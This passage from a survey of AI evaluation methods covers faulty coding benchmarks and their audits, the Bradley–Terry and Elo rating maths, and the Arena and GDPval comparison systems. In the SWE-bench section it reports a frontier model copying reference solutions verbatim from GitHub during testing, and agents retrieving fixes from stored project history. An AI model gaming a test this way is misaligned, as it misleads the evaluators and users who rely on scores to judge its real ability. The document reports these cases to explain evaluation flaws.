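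A model can pass an unfair test without having seen the original fix if it happens to make the same choice as the developers, perhaps by following conventions in the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call a task overspecified if at least one reasonable correct fix would fail its tests, so other correct fixes may still pass. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and both models judged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks to be overspecified. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of these tasks, compared with 88% of the others. With f at 23% and g at 31%, the ceiling is again about 84%. But this g comes from real systems, which may have solved some of the flagged tasks only because they had seen the fix.

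The less honest route is prior exposure to the original fix. A model that saw the fix in training knows the requirements that the description leaves out. It may also be able to look the fix up during the test. Scale AI found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. When Scale AI blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of them. The difference of 114 tasks is worth almost 16 points, more than the gap between 80.3% and a ceiling of 70%. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes agents finding fixes in a project's stored history.

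### Faults in both directions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it would mostly find faults that lower scores. Finding faults that raise scores requires checking the solutions that passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified. They had language models write additional tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong fixes and then writing tests to catch them. About one in five of the solutions that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041) failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

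Aggarwal and Hu made the opposite correction. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks so that other reasonable fixes would pass, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. Some of these passed only because weaker tests accept more solutions. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Counting all the new passes on flagged tasks as correct would raise each of the 30 best systems' scores by 6.6 to 12 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, since some of these solutions may be wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer check.

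The two corrections are similar in size, but you can't add them up to get a true score, because they cover different sets of systems and the studies may differ on what counts as a correct solution. Deciding that takes judgement when a request is vague. For example, one of the tests that Yu and colleagues added checks whether a database tool accepts a password that isn't text, such as a number. By their summary, the original request doesn't mention such passwords. They count 25 solutions as wrong for not handling them, but under Aggarwal and Hu's definition, the new test could itself be overspecified.

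Other kinds of benchmark also have both faults that lower scores and faults that raise them. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) corrects 15 CORE-Bench tasks that had errors such as wrong answers or unsolvable questions, and 20 that allowed shortcuts.

### The makers' repair

Scale AI responded to the problems in SWE-Bench Pro by building a revised version with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that automated audits had flagged. They corrected misleading descriptions but did not rewrite tests to match a description. To check a corrected description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new text alone, and the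 fix had to pass the hidden tests.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment doesn't work properly | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 141 | Lowers |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Raises |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | Raises |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Lowers |
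| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues count every task where they changed at least one of the task's own files, including 223 where they changed only grading files. Some of these tasks may already have been giving correct results. The 156 tasks with unstated requirements or contradictions, 21% of the benchmark, are closer to what OpenAI was looking for.

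Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, with no internet access. One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the original description led models to produce "Sample.app". No model had passed the task before Scale AI added the missing rule, and all five systems tested passed it afterwards. These results are strong evidence that many of the remaining failures on the old version came from faults in the benchmark. However, some repairs also give models more information, and the models may have seen the public fixes in training.

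The repair made the scores more accurate but left little room for the best models to improve. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 99.1%, are two tasks apart. Dan and colleagues selected 51 of the hardest tasks, but these don't separate the top four systems either. The full set is still useful for comparing weaker models, since the lowest of the 11 systems they tested scored 87.2%.

### Who finds the faults?

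OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmarks it audited. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that critics accused OpenAI of a double standard for disowning SWE-Bench Pro just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI also had something to gain from a move away from SWE-Bench Pro. In June 2026, before the audit came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis had replaced it with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points and moved it ahead of an Anthropic system with 73.

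The conflict of interest is a reason to ask which benchmarks a company chooses to audit, but the faults are still real. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Scale AI repaired or discarded even more, though it had good reason to defend its own benchmark. OpenAI had also withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had created.

Models did much of the searching for faulty tasks in all these audits. Aggarwal and Hu tested their pair of models on tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and earlier results. The pair flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and only 4% of the sound ones. Strong models also reveal faults by attempting the tasks, since some faults show up only when a model is good enough to write a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. By examining failed attempts, Dan and colleagues found 39 suspicious tasks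 that an audit of the descriptions and tests had missed.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of taking them from old projects. Tasks written this way can still be faulty. DeepSWE's task descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed, but *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 descriptions left out a requirement.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would show readers whether a ranking depends on faulty tasks. The SWE-bench Verified ranking may well depend on them, because 28 of the 30 best systems would change places if all the solutions that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct.

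## How can models be ranked without an answer key?

Better answer keys only help with tasks that have a correct answer. A cover letter, a legal memo or a web page can be good in many ways, and no list of reference answers covers them all. Even when a task has a right answer, writing and checking it takes a lot of expert time. Evaluators therefore often use pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two responses to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

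People also judge more consistently when they choose between two items than when they score one, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) notes. To score a single response, a judge has to keep a standard in mind, and that standard can shift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured such a shift on Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of two anonymous models. It analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again, so stricter newcomers can't be the whole explanation. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell by several points in 2023, when there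 were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Relative judgements are therefore steadier than absolute ones, but may not be perfectly stable.

Comparisons come in four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What a win means |
|---|---|---|
| People compare two models | Arena | A voter preferred this model's answer |
| People compare a model with an expert | GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks | A grader preferred the model's work to a professional's |
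| A model judge compares two models | AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions | Another language model preferred this answer |
| Rules decide a contest | Chess, programming contests | The model won under the rules |

The rules of a contest determine the winner, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In the other three arrangements, a win is only as meaningful as the judge's preference. The same mathematics can rank models from the results of all four.

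### From wins to ratings

A model's win rate depends on its opponents, so evaluators need a way to account for their strength. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 2 beats a model with strength 1 two-thirds of the time. The strengths have to be estimated from results. Suppose judges compare each pair of three models 100 times and never declare a tie.

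| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 110 |
| C | 30 | 30 | – | 60 |

No set of strengths fits this table exactly. A and B did equally well against C, which suggests that they are equally strong, but A beat B 60 to 40. The method of maximum likelihood chooses the strengths under which the observed results are most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, these strengths maximise

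log L = Σ wᵢⱼ · log( πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

At the maximum, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A simple way to get there is to start with all strengths at 1 and keep replacing each of them with

πᵢ ← Wᵢ / Σⱼ ( nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

where Wᵢ is the model's total wins and nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. The first round gives 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6. After more rounds the strengths settle in the ratio 2.70 to 2.03 to 1. The fitted model then expects A to beat B 57% of the time and C 73% of the time, which adds up to A's 130 wins.

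Leaderboards usually present strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The rating is Rᵢ = 400 · log₁₀ πᵢ plus a constant, so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. If we set C's rating to 1000, B gets 1123 and A gets 1172. Suppose another model, D, has faced only C and has won 70 of 100 comparisons. D's win rate is higher than A's 65%, but its rating is 1147, lower than A's, because all of its wins came against the weakest model.

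Chess organisations update ratings after each game instead of fitting all results together. The update is R ← R + K(y − P), where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the expected result and K sets the step size. The ratings therefore depend on the order of games. If two models start at 1000, K is 32 and each beats the other once, the one that won last ends up about 3 points ahead. That makes some sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but not for a fixed model. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, therefore use Bradley–Terry, which fits all the results at once. Many so-called Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale. Order can matter even when test programs decide the winner. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that the order of submissions and the choice of contests can drastically change a model's rating in programming contests.

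### How many comparisons does a ranking need?

In the example, A leads B by 49 points, with a standard error of about 29. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to 107 points, so 300 comparisons among three models have not shown that A is better than B. About 30% of the information about this gap comes indirectly, from A's and B's results against C.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for a single pair. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, you need about

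n ≈ 2.63 / (p − ½)²

comparisons, not counting ties, where p is the true probability that one model beats the other.

| Elo gap | Chance that the stronger model wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 39 |

Lee found that 17.6% of Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within 10 percentage points of an even split. By this rule, detecting a difference that small takes at least 263 votes. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the models are equal, because there are often too few votes to detect one.

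The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added, with 190 pairs for 20 models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) saves effort by using a sorting algorithm to decide which pairs to compare. Within a pair, the method favours prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. This produced good rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full budget. Lee proves that no way of allocating judgements among prompts helps much when all types of prompt are about equally informative. The results are compatible because choosing prompts helps much only when some are more informative than others, and Lee's proof doesn't cover the choice of pairs.

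### What should a tie count for?

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so evaluators often count each one as half a win for each model. This can change the ratings a lot. A record of 60 wins and 40 losses puts a model 70 points ahead, but adding 100 ties reduces the lead to 35.

More elaborate versions add a threshold, and the judge declares a tie if the difference between the models falls below it. These versions predict more ties between models of similar strength. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that the standard versions, which use a single threshold for all pairs, were off by more than 10% in predicting the number of ties in Arena data. The fit improved greatly when they let the threshold vary by pair.

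Whether a vote ends in a draw may depend more on the prompt than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1, but the gap between the models' ratings made little difference. Ignoring draws when updating ratings made predictions of later results more accurate, by between 0.5% and 3% on average depending on the rating system. A draw is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, because often the prompt was too easy to separate them.

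### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle. Cycles can arise even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the prompts are split equally among coding, where A is best and C worst; writing, where B is best and A worst; and mathematics, where C is best and B worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every pair is evenly matched.

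Judges can also be inconsistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two model judges compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were similar in strength. The preferences of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, were intransitive on 21% to 23%. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Judging each pair in both orders made GPT-4 Turbo more consistent, but some intransitive preferences remained even where position made no difference.

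The models' overall win rates contained no cycles, but the smaller inconsistencies still affected rankings. AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results avoids dependence on the baseline. It also brought the ranking slightly closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%.

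### No zero, no pass mark

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between ratings. If we add 500 points to every model, the predicted win rates stay the same. Someone has to fix the scale, for example by setting one model to 1000 or the average to zero. A rating doesn't measure whether a model is good enough for a job. If every model fails a task, one of them can still have the highest rating. Remeli and Hardt call this undetected failure "collective incompetence".

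Ratings also depend on which models are in the pool. If an exact copy of C joins the cycle of A, B and C above, B rises because it usually beats C, and A drops because it usually loses to C. B is now in first place although no model has changed. Duplicated prompts have a similar effect. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who keep adding models with the highest possible Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common among the prompts. The paper proposes treating evaluation as a game between models and prompts, with ratings that don't change when someone adds copies of either. An ordinary average may still suit an evaluator better if the common prompts reflect what users want.

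Comparing scores over time requires an anchor, a model that stays unchanged and keeps a fixed rating. If evaluators instead keep the average rating at zero, an unchanged model's rating falls whenever stronger models join. Evaluators must also keep testing the anchor, because the prompts and judges may change. An old anchor eventually becomes too weak to be informative, because a model 800 points behind wins only 1% of the time. Evaluators then need a chain of intermediate models to connect old and new ones, and each comparison in the chain adds error.

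A pass mark requires a separate, absolute judgement, such as Arena's "both are bad" button. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, because voters had become harder to please. Chen and colleagues show that unchanged models can also help correct for this drift. For each of 18 unchanged models, they used votes on other models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

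### Pairwise scores against average scores

Pairwise comparisons record which model won, but usually not by how much. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, examined when this helps and when it hurts. They used three datasets with reference answers, two for classification (toxic comments and review sentiment) and one for text generation. On each example, the model whose output was closer to the reference won. They then compared the Bradley–Terry ranking from these wins with rankings from ordinary measures such as accuracy.

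Pairwise scores were more stable when a model made rare but very large errors. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs in the text-generation task. Average measures of distance from the reference then put most of the altered models near the bottom, while the pairwise ranking stayed largely stable, because a terrible output counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse one does. This stability is an advantage when the rare errors are harmless formatting problems, but the average is a better guide when one output in 20 could cause serious damage.

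Average scores were more reliable when the measure was easy to define, and they needed less data. Pairwise scores did badly in three situations:

- **Models differed in confidence.** On the toxic comments, one model gave only the values 0 and 1, with nothing in between. It ranked first in the pairwise comparison with the lowest accuracy of the nine models, 75.4%, because each correct answer matched the reference perfectly and beat more cautious correct answers.
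- **Most comparisons were ties.** Rounding all outputs on the same task to 0 or 1 produced 88% ties, and the pairwise ranking then needed many more comparisons to become stable. In a simulation on the text-generation task, rankings held up well with up to 50% ties.
- **The models were equally good.** Three models that guessed at random all had an accuracy of 50%, but the pairwise ranking still favoured one of them.

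These results concern how to combine comparisons. They don't test judges, because the reference answers decided every winner. The evidence from the toxic comments is weaker because the true labels were not public, so Levtsov and Ustalov used the majority vote of the models being compared. All three datasets also predate current models. The recommendation to use averages where quality is easy to define and comparisons where it isn't follows from the mathematics as much as from the experiments.

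### Can comparison saturate?

Pairwise ratings have no maximum, but comparison can still saturate when every model faces the same fixed opponent. A win rate against an expert or a baseline model can't exceed 100%, and two models that win 97% and 98% of the time are as hard to separate as two models near the top of a static benchmark.

When models are compared with each other, the limit is what the judge can notice. To allow for careless raters, Aczel and colleagues assume that a rater makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

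P(i preferred to j) = q · πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − q) / 2

The same formula can describe a careful judge who sees a difference on only a share q of the tasks. If q is 0.2, even a vastly better model wins at most 60% of the time, so its lead looks like 70 points at most. Detecting a true gap of 100 points would then take about 3,350 comparisons instead of 134, because the number needed grows with 1/q². If q is 0, each model wins half the time in every pairing, and more comparisons don't help.

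Whether this happens depends on the judge and the task. A judge that sees only the chosen letters can't distinguish between two correct answers to a multiple-choice question. On longer outputs, a better judge can find differences that a worse one misses. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested 25 model judges on 1,000 pairs of records of AI agents at work. The judges' tie rates ranged from 3.4% to 56.9%, and the more accurate judges declared far fewer ties. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a tie counts as a failure to identify the better record. But many of the failures came from judges that used too few distinct scores, which suggests that some ties result from the scoring method rather than a lack of differences between the records.

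Comparing solutions can provide information about models' abilities even on tasks that every leading model solves. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A model judge compared correct solutions by newer models with correct solutions by older models of known ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Predictions based on scoring each solution separately did not significantly beat the baseline.

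The judge in this study usually saw each model's full reasoning, which many developers don't release. Hiding the reasoning made the error three to four times larger in science, coding and cybersecurity. The method was also unreliable when a new kind of model appeared. In tests on earlier periods, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods.

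## What do people measure when they compare outputs?

Ratings summarise judges' preferences, so their meaning depends on who the judges are and which tasks they see. Arena and GDPval are two of the best-known systems with human judges. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own prompts, while GDPval's experts judge work on predefined professional tasks.

### How Arena collects votes

The research organisation LMSYS launched Arena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has picked, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. As Chen and colleagues point out in their study of Arena's voters, the names appear only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there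 is no fixed set of questions to memorise.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site's method when the site had 240,000 votes. In June 2026 Arena, by then a company, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. These users aren't a random sample of people who use AI, since they choose whether to visit the site and whether to vote.

Google's models held the top three places on the main text leaderboard in the week of November 16, 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon 1513. On the Elo scale, a model with a 7-point lead is expected to win 51% of the time, and confirming that lead from direct comparisons alone would take about 26,000 votes, not counting ties. Even the model in 18th place, with 1490 points, would be expected to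 beat the leader 45% of the time. In early September, IT之家 listed the leader at 1507 ± 5 and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4, so it was unclear which was better.

Some of the data now comes from people who did not set out to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, and since May 2026 these votes have counted towards the rankings. The voters showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates each bias and subtracts it. Its separate ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, also uses signs of satisfaction such as whether people download the files an agent makes.

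### Separating style from content

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to estimate this effect. It was partly a response to complaints that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. The method adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

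log( P / (1 − P) ) = log πᵢ − log πⱼ + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Without the γ terms, this is the usual formula for the probability P that model i wins. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headers, bold passages or list items. Each γ is that feature's effect on votes, estimated together with the models' strengths.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one usually writes more and wins 60% of the time because voters like long answers. The ordinary formula rates that model 70 points higher. The extended formula can attribute the lead to length and give both models the same rating, because the lengths vary from prompt to prompt and each model wins half the time when the two answers are equally long. If one model's answers were always longer by the same amount, the effect of length couldn't be separated from that of quality using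 votes between those two models alone, and would have to be estimated from other pairs.

LMSYS found that the ranking changed once it controlled for style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed arena, points out that LMSYS could not tell whether style had misled voters or was a sign of a better answer. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one skips, and style control would then take away credit that the model deserves. The method also adjusts only for the features it counts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone.

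People also want different things from an answer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 128,317 Arena votes to estimate how much voters care about accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows each user the one that best suits their tastes and prompt. They predicted that users would prefer this answer to one from the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time, or 54% without information about their tastes. The personalised service chose models with lower benchmark scores on average. The top model on Arena is therefore the best for an average voter, but many users would be happier with another one.

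### The dispute over private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million votes and 243 models and argued that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. A company could test many variants, release the best one and never publish the other scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

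Part of the advantage is luck, as when developers pick the best of many scores on a static benchmark. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

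A simple calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. That is much less than 50 or 100 points, but twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance, as Arena pointed out. The experiment still shows that models can rank a few places apart without differing in quality.

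The other part of the advantage would persist as new votes came in, because variants really do differ in how much voters like them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. According to The Decoder, the operators consider it a good thing if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. This is a fair defence of a ranking of preferences, but it is weaker if readers take the ranking to measure general ability.

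A company can enter one version of a model in Arena and release another to the public, as Meta did with Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

Singh and colleagues also criticised unequal access to data. Developers who run their models on their own servers receive the prompts that visitors send to those models, and can train on them. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed their models more often. On some days, one model from one of these companies took part in 34% of all votes, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

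Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of it in the mix. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge. The experiment doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on Arena itself, but ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's. Training on more Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks, which suggests that the models had specialised in Arena's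 kind of prompt.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. The table compares them with the five changes Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Not adopted; developers get these scores privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit; depends on Arena's capacity |
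| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has also added safeguards. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers who want a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. These rules address lucky scores and mismatches like the one over Llama 4, but a company with many variants can still pick the one that voters like best.

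### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the real work of experienced professionals. It covers 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and social workers. These come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and are the occupations in each sector with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The full test has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

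Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

Other professionals in the same occupation receive the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and rank the work. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts by each model at each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

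Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, so an individual verdict is quite unreliable, though averaging many verdicts reduces the noise. However, grading the same task nine times doesn't replace having more tasks. The standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 3.4 points if all nine verdicts on a task always agreed, and 1.1 points if they were independent. The true figure is somewhere in between.

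Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate in the first results, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the expert's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%. Claude was particularly good at layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by about 5 points. Good presentation is part of professional work, so it's reasonable for experts to reward it, but as a result a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors.

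A win rate also counts all losses the same. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

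| | Arena | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | Visitors | Professionals, to represent their jobs |
| Who judges | The visitor who wrote the prompt | Other professionals in the same occupation |
| What a model is compared with | Another model | An expert's work |
| Do the tasks change? | Yes, constantly | No |

Arena measures which outputs its visitors prefer on prompts they choose, while GDPval measures which outputs experts prefer on tasks with full instructions. Real work often lacks such instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval's public tasks are also fixed, like those of any static benchmark, so developers can tune their models to them even though the tasks have no answer key.

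### Do judges notice errors?

Neither system checks directly whether an answer is correct. An error affects the result only if the judge sees it and cares about it.

Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* (2025) by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities substantially improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. The crowd workers probably often missed the errors, since a separate accuracy rating should have helped if they had noticed them but cared more about style.

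The same thing happens in ordinary conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations with language models and found errors in nine of the 12 responses that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented titles by real authors. Two users picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning a model until it made something up. These numbers are very small, but they show how much a user's ability to catch errors depends on what they already know.

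Arena has acknowledged the problem. In July 2026 it published an audit in which AI agents searched the web to check more than 2 million claims from models' answers. In the text comparisons, answers contained an average of five claims that the agents could check, and 87% of these were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers. Arena found only a weak correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. The correlation would probably not be perfect even if voters caught every error, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but isn't very useful. Arena now offers an optional ranking in which factuality counts for 25%, and most of the top models lose points as that weight increases.

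Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy was the quality Arena's voters valued most. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and estimated its effect on votes while holding style constant. This is compatible with the previous finding because only 9% of the variation in accuracy was between models, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Voters can therefore tend to choose the more accurate of two answers even though a model's overall rating is a weak indicator of its accuracy. Both studies rely on AI to judge what is true, so neither has an independent ground truth.

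Agreement with experts is limited evidence that voters are right. Chiang and colleagues reported that Arena's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, found 68% agreement between users and experts on a sample of 100 votes, not counting ties, where guessing would give 50%. That is close to the 71% agreement between GDPval's experts, although the tasks are very different. This agreement suggests that the votes aren't random, but a user and an expert can both like a well-organised answer and miss the same wrong number in it if neither checks it.

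### When models usually beat the expert

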